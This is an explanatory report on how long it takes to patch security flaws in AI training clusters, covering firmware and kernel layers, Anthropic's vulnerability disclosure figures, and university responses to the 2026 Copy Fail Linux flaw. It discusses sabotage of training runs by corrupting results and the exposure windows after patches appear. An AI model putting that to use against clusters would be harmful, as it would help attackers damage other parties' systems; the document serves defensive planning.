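# The time between finding and fixing security flaws in running AI training clusters

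## What it takes to fix a flaw in an AI training cluster

A training cluster is a group of linked servers, thousands of them for the largest models, whose AI chips work together for weeks or months on a training run, the computation that produces one model. Like all large computer systems, clusters contain flaws, which are mistakes in software, hardware or firmware (the built-in software that runs a device) that an attacker can use to get in, take over machines or spoil their work. AI systems now find flaws much faster than people can repair them. The developer with the strongest AI, the leader, can therefore search its own cluster before a rival with weaker AI can. But finding the flaws first may not protect the cluster if repair is slow.

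Once a flaw is found, someone has to write a patch (a change to software or firmware that removes the flaw), and an operator has to install it on every affected server, possibly in the middle of a training run. In May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers hidden flaws in quick succession, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

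### Why one bad server harms the whole run

In synchronised training, each server works on its own share of the job, exchanges results with the others, and needs the combined result before it can continue. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), which describes a simulator of failures in such clusters, explains that when one server fails, the entire job fails and has to restart. It restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state, and loses whatever it had computed since. Even without a failure, slow exchanges among a few chips can hold back the whole job, as Meta noted in a June 2024 account of its training systems.

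A server that keeps running but returns wrong numbers is probably worse than either. The exchange mixes the wrong numbers into the other servers' numbers, nothing crashes, and every checkpoint saved afterwards contains the damage.

A state might want to cause this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states have grounds to stop a rival's AI project early because it could end in a lasting monopoly on power or in a system nobody controls. The paper proposes a standoff in which any state that bids for such a monopoly must expect disabling sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses the same proposal, lists covert sabotage, open cyberattack and physical attack as the means, and questions how vulnerable a well-funded and perhaps state-backed project would be to cyberattack. If such projects became very resistant to it, deterrence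 would rest on missiles alone, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

Stealing a model leaves the training run unharmed, but the thief has to copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and move a very large file out of the cluster unnoticed. Limits on outgoing traffic make this harder. They do little against a saboteur, who can stop servers, poison the training data or alter results without taking anything out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes theft from sabotage when it considers deterrence by sabotage, which needs security strong enough to keep non-state groups from getting models, yet weak enough for states to sabotage one another.

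Weights are worth most to a thief near the end of a run, whereas a saboteur can exploit an open flaw on any day of it. Delay alone may satisfy a saboteur, so the leader could help the saboteur by halting the run for emergency repairs.

### The layers of a cluster

*Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides a cluster into four layers: hardware, firmware, management software that diagnoses faults, and orchestration, which takes servers out of service and returns them. Security repairs require a finer division, because usually only a layer's author can patch it properly.

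| Layer | What it does | Who writes it | What a change usually interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and their firmware | Perform the arithmetic of training | The chip maker, most often NVIDIA | The whole server, which must power off and on |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Gives administrators remote control of a server | The server maker, often with an outside firmware supplier | The BMC, which restarts by itself |
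| Drivers | Let the operating system use the chips and network cards | The chip or card maker | Every job that uses the device; often the whole server |
| Operating system kernel | Controls memory, devices and running programs | The Linux developers; distributors package their work | The whole server, unless a live patch exists |
| Network cards and switches | Carry the exchange between servers | The network vendor, again often NVIDIA | The server or the switch |
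| Shared storage | Holds training data and checkpoints | Storage vendors and open-source projects | Storage servers can often take turns; software on the training servers may need a restart |
| Job scheduler | Assigns servers to jobs | Open-source projects, plus the operator's own tools | Usually the scheduler alone |
| Containers | Package a program with the libraries it needs and separate it from the rest of the server | Open-source projects and NVIDIA; the developer fills them | The job |
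| Training code | Defines the model and the training steps | The AI developer, on top of open-source frameworks | The job |

The leader has full control over only the bottom row. It can write a kernel patch and run it privately, but normally the Linux developers accept a patch, distributors build it into their versions, and operators adopt those versions. Some patches take effect without a restart. Microsoft ships these "hotpatches" for certain Windows flaws, and Linux has a similar technique, but neither covers every change.

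The BMC is a small computer inside each server that runs independently of the server's operating system. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that its capabilities persist even after the server shuts down. Fixing its firmware can involve a long chain of suppliers. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's researchers found flaws in BMC firmware that many data centres use. A separate company, American Megatrends, had written the firmware, so NVIDIA reported the flaws to it. American Megatrends then patched them and coordinated fixes across its customers.

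The restart needed after a firmware update depends on which part of the server was updated. For servers with H100 and H200 chips, NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* calls for resetting only the BMC after a BMC update, but power cycling the whole system after an update to the chips' tray or to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. Certain small control chips load new firmware only after someone cuts mains power, by hand or through a remotely controlled power unit. The procedure for the newer B300 servers is longer. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* tells operators to first stop all activity on the chips, including the command that displays their status, and warns that a heavy load during the update can leave a component unusable. The mains power cycle near the end resets the BMC's login to its factory default, so the operator has to set a new password before putting the server back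 to work.

Layers also constrain each other. In its guide for GB200 racks, which hold servers and switches as one unit, NVIDIA requires the latest matching "recipe" of firmware and software on both. Patching one part may therefore mean changing several others, which creates more chances for something to go wrong. Kulkarni and colleagues found that, among 72,550 repair tickets one very large operator accumulated over four years, those confined to one layer took an average of 5.5 days to resolve, while those spanning all four took 36.5. These tickets were for equipment faults rather than security flaws, so the ratio may not carry over, but it is surely also hard to work out which layer is causing a security problem.

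Fixing a flaw in a rented cluster also involves the cloud company. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that frontier developers renting from specialised AI cloud companies take whole physical servers, known as "bare metal", and generally allow the cloud company only read access to their systems. The developer therefore has to do much of the patching, and some parts are easy to miss. For example, certain network cards contain a small computer with its own operating system, which doesn't change when the server's software is reinstalled.

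### One flaw from discovery to repair

Suppose the leader's AI examines the firmware of the network cards in the leader's cluster and finds a flaw that would let an attacker who has access to one server run commands on its card. Engineers first have to confirm the flaw by reproducing it on a spare server, then check which cards and firmware versions it affects. They then report it privately to the card's maker, whose staff must read the report, repeat the test and decide how urgent the flaw is.

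At this point the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that no patch is available. Some papers define the term more narrowly. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) uses it for flaws that the software's maintainers do not know about, while *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts only flaws that attackers exploited before a public patch. The broader definition suits a cluster's owner better, because the servers are just as exposed after the maker learns of the flaw as before.

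While waiting for a permanent fix, the leader can apply a mitigation, a measure that makes the flaw harder to reach or use without removing it, such as turning off the faulty feature or closing logins to the affected servers. Mitigations can take minutes, and many require no restart. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, advises organisations to prepare several kinds of mitigation in advance and to schedule their replacement by a permanent fix.

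The maker of the flawed component writes the patch, checks that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else, and builds it into a firmware release. The server maker may then have to approve that release for its own machines and publish instructions. Souppaya and Scarfone say that a patch arrives days, weeks or months after a flaw becomes known. Large customers can sometimes prepare before a flaw is made public. Nanos and colleagues urge cloud companies to join an NVIDIA programme that shares undisclosed flaws under embargo, so that patches are ready to roll out when the flaws are announced.

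Once the patch is released, the flaw becomes an n-day, a flaw with a public patch that some machines still lack, which is dangerous for operators who are slow to install it. Xiao and colleagues explain that an attacker can compare the old version with the new one and work back from the changes to the flaw. A rival whose AI could never have found the flaw unaided may manage this much easier task. The exposure window, the period in which an attacker knows of an unfixed flaw and can reach it, may therefore open on the day the patch appears.

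The operator could install the patch at once, but an untested change to thousands of servers might stop the training run. Souppaya and Scarfone note that installing patches faster leaves attackers less time but raises the risk of disruption, while testing does the reverse. Their usual compromise is to patch a few machines first and watch them for days or weeks in routine cases, or for minutes or hours in an emergency. Change control, the rules and approvals that govern when anyone may alter a running system, adds further delay.

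Installing an update on a network card is slow. According to Lenovo's instructions for its GB300 servers, the operator must update each port of the card individually and then cut and restore the server's power. Before that, the operator has to drain the server, which means giving it no new work and letting its current jobs finish. Draining works well on a cluster that runs many short jobs, but a training run may have two months left, and the flaw would stay open until it finished.

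One alternative is a rolling update, in which the operator takes one small group of servers (a maintenance domain) out of service at a time and updates it while the rest keep working. Synchronised training makes this slow. Pattabiraman and colleagues give the example of a job on 4,096 servers with 16 spares. Replacing 16 servers at a time would take 256 rounds, each of which would restart the job from a checkpoint. At ten minutes per restart, the paper's illustrative figure, the run would lose about 43 hours. Saving a checkpoint, stopping the job once and updating all the servers in parallel could well be quicker, but it would expose the entire cluster to a bad patch at once.

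A third option, drawn from guidance for other industries, is to isolate the vulnerable equipment. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend this for equipment that must run uninterrupted for long periods, which they class as "unpatchable". *Superintelligence Strategy* attributes years of "patch lag" in power and water systems partly to the same need for continuous operation. A training cluster fits that description only loosely, because it can stop and resume from a checkpoint. The leader has to weigh how much it would lose by stopping.

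Finally, the operator verifies the update by reading the firmware version from every card and confirming that the new one is running. Servers that were offline during the update are easy to overlook. One that was away for repair can return a week later with the old firmware, and so can a spare that nobody switched on.

### Adding up the delays

Remediation latency is the time from discovering a flaw to having a working fix on every affected machine. When the stages follow one another, it is their sum:

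remediation latency = confirming + reporting + writing + releasing + testing + installing + verifying

In a hypothetical case, the stages take 4, 2, 14, 20, 7, 21 and 2 days, for a total of 70. An AI that confirms the flaw in 1 day instead of 4 and drafts a sound patch in 1 day instead of 14 would cut the total to 54 days. Even if both stages took no time, 52 days would remain, mostly for release and installation. Overlapping the stages helps more than speeding up the quick ones. For example, an operator with early notice can schedule the restart while the maker is still writing the patch.

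The time to fix a flaw is measured from its discovery, so it excludes the search. Better AI discovery shortens the search, and it also shortens confirmation when the AI produces a working demonstration of the flaw. A clear demonstration also helps the maker read the report faster. Better discovery doesn't reduce the hours a server spends powering off and on. Finding a flaw early lets repair start sooner, perhaps by as much as the capability lag, which is the time a rival takes to reach an AI capability the leader already has.

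Finding many flaws can lengthen the later stages of fixing them. Souppaya and Scarfone list limited resources among the ordinary reasons why patches wait, and a maker that receives three hundred reports in a month has to queue most of them. More patches need not mean more restarts, since one restart can activate many patches. But an operator who saves up patches to avoid interrupting the training run leaves the first flaw in the batch open until the last patch is ready.

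## Anthropic's ledger of flaws found and flaws fixed

The most detailed public count of flaws waiting for repair comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding flaws, so they can search their own software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update from 22 May, reports that after one month about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, meaning those rated critical or high, the top two of four severity grades.

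Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and outsiders can follow only this part of the work. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that Anthropic's public records do not include the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products.

### From candidate to upstream fix

A scan produces candidates, which are crashes or suspected flaws that nobody has checked. Anthropic passes some of them to one of six outside security firms. The firm tries to reproduce the problem, judges how severe it is, and writes a report for the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code. The maintainers may reply, and may eventually release a patch. A patch from a program's original developers is called an upstream fix, and distributors and operators still have to adopt it. Anthropic also sends some reports to maintainers without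 the outside check, for instance when they ask to see everything.

On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Claude has flagged a possible flaw |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | An outside firm has examined the candidate |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | The firm has judged the flaw to be real |
| Reported | 5,087 | Maintainers have received a report |
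| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers have replied |
| Patched upstream | 629 | Maintainers have released a patch |

Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports went through an outside firm. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, and some of those may be false alarms. The reports are therefore not simply a subset of the 6,009 confirmed flaws, although the table looks like a funnel.

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them (629 of 5,087). These seem to be the latest figures, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still gave them on 30 November.

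The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched roughly doubled between May and November. The Next Web reported 97 patches in May for flaws of all grades, and Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, put the number of reports at that time at 1,596 (Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*), so 6% had been patched. The November share is slightly below the 14% of serious flaws (75 of 530) that maintainers had patched in May, but the two aren't comparable because the November figure covers flaws of all grades.

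The backlog of reported flaws without a patch still grew, from about 1,500 in May to about 4,460 in November. The dashboard showed 421 patches in late August, so maintainers added 208 in the next 68 days, or about three a day. At that pace, they would need four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent them no more reports. The actual time should be shorter, since some of the reports will turn out to be wrong.

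All of this covers only the early part of the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. Anthropic notes that a released patch may not be widely installed, so the share of flaws fixed on every affected machine must be below 12%, perhaps far below.

### How the hashes work

Anthropic cannot publish the details of an unpatched flaw without helping attackers, but outsiders have little reason to trust a count of flaws published without details. It partly addresses this problem with a public ledger that has one entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Each entry contains a hash, a string of characters that a fixed formula computes from a document. Anyone who has the document can recompute the hash, but nobody can feasibly recover the document from the hash or write a different document with the same hash.

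According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the document behind each hash names the project, the version of the code and the location of the flaw. It also gives a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the severity ratings at the time, and a second hash for the program that demonstrates it. At first, outsiders see only the document's hash and a date. Once maintainers have the report, Anthropic adds the severity and the date of discovery. It names the project only after the disclosure window, the time it allows for a private repair, has closed. It then publishes the document, and readers can check that it matches the original hash.

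If a hash appears in August and the matching document in December, Anthropic cannot have written that document in November after reading someone else's patch. The match doesn't prove that the flaw was real or serious. It also shows only that the document existed by the day the hash became public, because the commitment date beside each entry comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier. The difference between the two dates matters in practice because Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice by early September, both times in bulk, as Garrity (2026) observed in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

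### An average of two weeks, and a growing backlog

In its May update, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. At the time, 455 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported had no patch. These statements can both be true because the average can include only flaws that have been patched.

Suppose that maintainers receive ten reports on 1 March. They patch one flaw after 10 days and another after 18. On 30 April, 60 days after the reports arrived, the other eight are still open. The average repair time is

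(10 + 18) / 2 = 14 days

Now suppose that the maintainers patch all eight remaining flaws on that very day. The average over all ten becomes

(10 + 18 + 8 × 60) / 10 = 50.8 days

If they don't, it will end up higher still. The two-week average describes the flaws that were quick to fix.

The distortion is worse when the programme is growing fast. A flaw reported three weeks ago can enter the average only if someone patched it within three weeks, so when reports surge, the quick fixes are counted first and the slow ones months later. A fairer measure would be how many of the flaws reported in a given month were still open after 30, 60 and 90 days. Operators need that figure to estimate how long a cluster will wait for a typical patch, and the two-week average could mislead them badly.

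### Why the patches are slow

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still early in the 90-day disclosure window. Some maintainers patch a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for these patches itself and probably misses a few. And the people who handle security reports already had too many.

The first reason has since weakened. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed the 90-day limit without being made public. The maintainers of the affected software have 30 more days before Anthropic publishes the reports.

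The shortage of people is harder to dismiss, and it affects both the reviewers who check candidate flaws and the maintainers who patch them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had checked about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Many of the maintainers are volunteers, who also have to deal with many poor AI-written reports from other people. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic now agrees on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports.

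More reviewers would not help much while maintainers are this busy, since confirmed flaws would then wait for maintainers to fix them. Anthropic's newest service, OSS Scanner, has a similar problem because it shortens the reporting stage by leaving maintainers to confirm the flaws. Projects that join the service, which opened on 8 October, receive reports directly from the models with no human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) presents this as an optional fast track for projects that already keep up with verified reports.

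That work can be considerable. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg examined 34 of them and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were real but of low severity. According to Cornelißen, curl has required people since 26 October to file reports of low and medium severity in public because so many were arriving from all sides. One project's experience may not be typical, but checking those 19 reports took time that Stenberg could have spent on patches.

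Anthropic includes a proposed patch or mitigation with its reports where it can. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security. The credits could pay for checking reports and drafting patches, but someone who knows the project still has to decide whether a change is safe to release.

For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will cut the time it allows for repair before disclosure from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. It argues that the 90-day window was based on the assumption that a flaw would stay secret for months, but different AI models increasingly find the same flaws. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details.

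If a patch comes out two months before a training run ends, and the operator waits until the run ends to install it, the technical details will be public for the second of those months. Anthropic says it will agree on a different schedule with the vendor for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether the software in a training cluster would qualify.

### Firms that repair their own code

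Companies that fix their own software have been much faster. Claude Security lets a company scan its own code and generate proposed fixes. In the three weeks after its release, users patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview. That is about 100 a day, compared with three a day for open-source maintainers in the autumn. In its May update, Anthropic said most of the difference arose because a company can change its own code, whereas an open-source fix usually requires a volunteer maintainer and a coordinated disclosure.

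The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is rough. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the tool found in those three weeks, how severe they were, or how many companies took part, so nobody can calculate the share the companies fixed. Nobody can calculate that share for Anthropic's internal systems either, where the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues, EconoTimes reported in November.

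In a training cluster, the leader has this speed advantage only for its training code and its own tools. Vendors such as NVIDIA also repair their own code and may well write a patch quickly, but the leader cannot make them release it any sooner. The leader's own fixes are therefore probably weak evidence of how fast its whole cluster could be repaired.

### The dispute over the numbers

VulnCheck has followed Glasswing closely since April and is its most persistent critic. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November, Garrity compared 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and noted that the number of fixes had risen by only 15 since September. The dashboard showed 629 patches on the date of those figures, nearly three times as many.

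The 217 come from the ledger, where each entry has a status. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. Without the 1,654 duplicates and the 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn, 5,276 remain, which Poireault breaks down as follows:

193 not yet reported + 4,866 reported + 217 fixed = 5,276

The last two groups add up to 5,083, almost the same as the 5,087 reports on the dashboard, so the two sources differ mainly in how many of the reported flaws have a patch. Cornelißen treats the 217 as part of the 629. If that is right, the other 412 patched flaws are still listed as "disclosed" in the ledger.

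Secrecy may be part of the reason. Anthropic's policy was to wait 45 days after a patch before giving full details, and the entries marked "fixed" seem to be ones whose details are already public. But the waiting period cannot explain the whole gap, because the dashboard had already reached 421 patches by late August, more than 45 days before the November update, so around 200 more flaws should have been ready for the ledger. Slow record-keeping probably explains much of that difference. VulnCheck's own search supports this, as it found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the standard public catalogue of flaws, twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

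629 is the better number for judging how fast maintainers work, though outsiders can check far less of it. VulnCheck's denominator is also unfair to the maintainers, because no outside firm has reviewed 31,590 of the 37,966 candidates, and nobody can patch a flaw they haven't heard about. The central complaint still holds after these corrections, since more than 87% of the reported flaws had no patch by Anthropic's own count.

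VulnCheck also questions the share of reviewed candidates that Anthropic considers real, which rose to 94.2% even as duplicates and withdrawals increased. Anthropic's definition explains most of this, because the figure includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. It covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms have reviewed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) notes that the figure doesn't measure repairs.

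The complaint about severity is stronger. In September Garrity found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had graded, Claude rated 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic replies on the dashboard that projects often have their own severity rules, which Claude cannot see when it assigns a grade. The outside firms agreed with Claude more often than the maintainers did, giving the same grade to 88% of 1,868 flaws. But they agreed on only 170 of the 302 flaws that Claude called critical.

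An operator might use these grades to decide when to patch, stopping a training run for a critical flaw but leaving a medium one until the next planned restart. If Claude tends to overrate severity, an operator who relies on its grades will interrupt training too often or start to ignore the warnings.

Other objections concern missing detail. In June Garrity complained that the ledger gave severity grades without the measurements behind them, such as how easily an attacker can reach the flaw, so nobody could work out why Claude's grades were higher. That month the computer security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in a short post, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic expected readers to take its word, but he did not say that any particular number was wrong. He also denied that Mythos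 finds flaws better than other models do, and if that is right, keeping the details secret protects less than Anthropic hopes.

Before either of them wrote, Anthropic had explained that it kept details secret because publishing them before a patch is widely installed would put users at risk. It has since released the details of many patched flaws, which readers can check against the hashes. It does not seem to have answered VulnCheck's November analysis directly. Poireault's magazine asked Anthropic for comment when it covered the analysis, but had received none by publication. VulnCheck has its own interest here, as Cornelißen points out, because it sells data about software flaws and ended its post with an advertisement.

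### Flaws in software that training clusters use

Three of the projects on the dashboard are common in training clusters. Two of the listed flaws are in the Linux kernel, and each lets someone with an ordinary account on a server take full control of it. Another is in runc, a program that starts containers, and could let a malicious container image write to the server's files outside the container. The fourth, listed as critical, is in OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections and digital signatures. All four are now public, so an unpatched cluster is exposed to anyone who reads the list. Because Anthropic reports only on open-source projects here, the dashboard doesn't show how many flaws remain in closed firmware for chips, network cards or BMCs.

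Anthropic says that it and its partner firms have confirmed many other flaws that they lack the capacity to report to the maintainers. In May, this backlog included 827 flaws that Anthropic considered serious. Anthropic gives no such figure for November, but the partner firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by then and only 1,862 reports had gone out by that route, so the backlog could have been as large as 4,147. The true number is probably smaller, because the confirmed flaws include duplicates.

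Until Anthropic reports such a flaw, only Anthropic and the firm that confirmed it know about it, unless someone else has found it too. If the flaw is in the Linux kernel, the kernel's developers can't start on a patch, and the operators of other clusters don't know they need a mitigation. Anthropic trains frontier models itself, so it could in principle protect its own cluster first, by closing off the vulnerable feature or running a private patch.

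That advantage lasts only until someone else finds the flaw. By September, Garrity had counted 18 published flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Those 18 are known because whoever found them had them fixed, whereas an attacker would have kept the flaw secret.

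## How computing centres handled the Linux kernel flaws of 2026

Frontier AI developers rarely describe how they patch a cluster during training, but university and national computing centres publish notices about their patching because they owe users an explanation when they shut machines down. In 2026 these centres had to respond to a series of serious flaws in the Linux kernel, which almost every large cluster runs. Their notices are the best public evidence of how operators choose between interrupting jobs and leaving a flaw unpatched.

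Hundreds or thousands of researchers and students have accounts on a typical computing centre's cluster, many from other institutions, and they run whatever code they like. A small staff maintains the cluster. Most jobs finish within hours or days and use only part of the cluster, so each user loses a limited amount of work if everything is stopped. A frontier AI developer has far more engineers and gives far fewer people access, but one of its jobs can fill thousands of servers for months.

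### Copy Fail

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) was a flaw in the part of the kernel that provides encryption functions to other programs. It let anyone with an ordinary account on a server become root, the administrator who can read and change everything there. A program inside a container could also use it to take over the server it ran on. An attacker first needed an account or some other way to run code on the server, because the flaw didn't give access from the internet. It dated from 2017, and nearly every mainstream version of Linux released since contained it.

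The security company Theori found the flaw with its AI tool, Xint Code. The scan took about an hour, according to *Copy Fail*, Xint Code's page announcing the flaw. A patch took six weeks to reach many of the centres, which commonly run Red Hat Enterprise Linux or a free system built to match it, such as AlmaLinux or Rocky Linux. Most of the dates below come from Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026).

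| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Theori reports the flaw privately to the kernel's developers |
| 1 April | The developers add a fix to the main version of the kernel |
| 11 April | The fix reaches the two newest stable series |
| 22 April | The flaw gets a public catalogue entry; Red Hat learns of it and rates it moderate |
| 29 April | Theori publishes a description and a working exploit; Red Hat makes the fix urgent |
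| 1 May | AlmaLinux releases patched kernels; the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaw as one that attackers are using |
| 4 May | Red Hat releases its first patched kernel |

Red Hat's customers therefore waited 42 days from the first report:

9 (writing the patch) + 21 (Red Hat unaware) + 7 (rated moderate) + 5 (treated as urgent) = 42

Programming took up little of this time, and an AI that wrote perfect patches instantly would have saved at most the first nine days. The fix was then in the kernel's public source code for three weeks before Red Hat learned of the flaw. Red Hat gave it ordinary priority for another week, and once an exploit was public, took five days to release a fix.

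AlmaLinux released patched kernels even sooner, on the evening of 1 May. It normally follows Red Hat, but this time it built the kernels itself from the upstream fix and asked its users to test them before release (AlmaLinux, 2026).

The upstream fix had also reached only some versions of the kernel. The developers maintain several older series and must patch each one separately. Menzel (2026), in *copy.fail and backport to LTS 6.12 and earlier*, noted that series 6.18 and 6.19 received the fix on 11 April, but 6.12 and older ones seemed to lack it when the exploit came out. AlmaLinux 10 is based on 6.12 and AlmaLinux 9 on 5.14. The dates from Red Hat and AlmaLinux contradict the claim in CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* that the major distributions had issued patches before Theori published.

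### Who should have warned the distributors

Red Hat did not know about the flaw during those three weeks, which led to an argument on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel series, had said that the fix was already in releases that people should be running. A list member called Solar Designer objected that distributors had received no usable warning. The kernel team had published severity scores for 168 flaws on 25 April alone, ranging from 7.1 to 9.8 out of 10, and Copy Fail's 7.8 did not stand out. Solar Designer asked the team to warn distributors privately, about a week before publication, whenever it knew a flaw would attract attention.

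In *CVE-2026-31431*, Kroah-Hartman (2026) refused, writing that the team may not tell anyone about a flaw early unless it tells everyone about everything, because government agencies would accept no other policy. He also denied that the team had known an exploit was imminent, saying that researchers don't have to announce their plans. Three days later, in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (Kroah-Hartman, 2026), he added that the team's role ends once a fix is in the main kernel. When asked whether Theori had shown the team how severe the flaw was, he said he could not remember after hundreds or perhaps thousands of later reports.

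Theori was probably in the best position to give the warning, because it knew how easy the attack was and when it would publish. It had waited four weeks after the upstream fix, which would have been plenty of time if the distributors had understood what the fix was for. The kernel project's instructions also discourage people who report flaws from contacting the distributors' private list too early. Two of Theori's founders later discussed the episode on a podcast, whose summary (Wilson, 2026, *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways*) concedes that "mistakes were made".

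An incident in late summer went much better. SchedMD, the company that develops the Slurm job scheduler, told its users privately that it would publish fixes for several flaws on 2 September. On 24 August the University of California, Davis, announced a maintenance period for 2 September and said its scheduler would not start any job that would overlap the restart. UC Davis HPC's *Emergency Slurm update September 2nd* (2026) calls the update an emergency, but users had nine days to plan around it. Early notice is harder to arrange for the kernel, which has many distributors and no single company in charge.

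### Closing the logins or stopping the jobs

On the morning of 30 April, anyone could download a program that gave an ordinary user root access, and many centres had no patch to install.

EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, closed the logins to its clusters but let running jobs continue. Its computing group, SCITAS, told users in *Security Incident* that it was waiting for official patches, which would need a coordinated restart. The university had no common policy, so each unit had to judge the risk for itself. While it waited, SCITAS searched its logs, verified its installed programs and changed passwords. It found no sign of a break-in. On 1 May, after the jobs had run for about another day, it began restarting both login and compute servers, according to its *Security Update*.

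Closing the logins keeps out new attackers but does not stop code that is already on the cluster. A user with a job in progress could still have attacked the server it was running on, and so could an intruder who had submitted a job from a stolen account.

Harvard began the same way but changed its plan within a day. Late on 29 April it shut its login servers and told users that jobs would keep running. The next day it announced that it would restart every server from 1 pm and that unfinished jobs would end. *Login and OOD node access restricted due to serious security issue* (FAS Research Computing, 2026) explains that the only mitigation the staff had found required a restart.

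The University of Geneva immediately rebooted its three login servers and drained the rest of the cluster so that running jobs could finish. The university's *Immediate maintenance* does not name the flaw, so the university may have been responding to a different one.

Early in the afternoon of 30 April, Georgia Tech gave its users about an hour and a half's notice that it would shut down every server in three clusters at 3 pm and interrupt all running jobs, although it knew that conference and course deadlines were close. Staff worked through nearly 2,000 compute servers. The first cluster was back the next morning, and Georgia Tech's *Remediation work for Linux vulnerability* (2026) records a total of 22 hours and 48 minutes. The university refunded cancelled jobs on two of the clusters. It reported "mitigations" and "fixes" rather than patched kernels, so it is unclear whether it had removed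 the flaw or only blocked it when the servers came back.

Other centres also interrupted service. Norway's Sigma2 patched three national clusters and had them running again in about eight hours (Sigma2, *Security incident, copy.fail*, 2026). Penn State preferred a quick reboot, which killed all running jobs, to continued exposure (Penn State ICDS, *Security Advisory 2026-04-30*, 2026). The University of Wisconsin–Madison's CHTC turned off all its user-facing servers before it had a fix ready, and expected them to stay off until at least the next day (CHTC, 2026).

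No outside authority forced any of these centres to act on the first day. The European Grid Infrastructure, which links computing centres across Europe, was comparatively strict, but EGI SVG's *CRITICAL risk Linux kernel vulnerability* (2026) gave sites until 13 May, two weeks after the exploit appeared. Sites that had not patched, mitigated or switched off their affected services by then faced suspension.

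Closing the logins would probably work better on a training cluster than at a university, because the developer wrote the large job that is running and knows most of what is in it. Theori's page rates the risk as high for servers that many users share and only medium where a single team has access. A medium risk is still serious for a cluster that a state wants to break into. An attacker who steals an employee's password, or hides code in an outside package that the training job loads, starts with the same access as a student with an account.

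### Blocking the flaw without a restart

Together AI rents out GPU servers for training and running AI models, so its position is closer to a frontier developer's. *From 732 bytes to nowhere* (2026) describes how the company dealt with Copy Fail across its fleet within hours, without restarting anything. Its engineers unloaded the vulnerable component from the running kernels and moved its file so that no program could load it again. They also set their management software to treat a server as unhealthy until both steps were complete.

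This worked because Together AI's training and inference servers never used the component. Replacing the kernels was a separate and slower task. The company planned to test patched kernels for stability, performance and compatibility with GPU drivers on clusters that resembled its heaviest workloads, before introducing them region by region. Its own account, dated 30 April, does not include the number of servers or the date the last one was patched.

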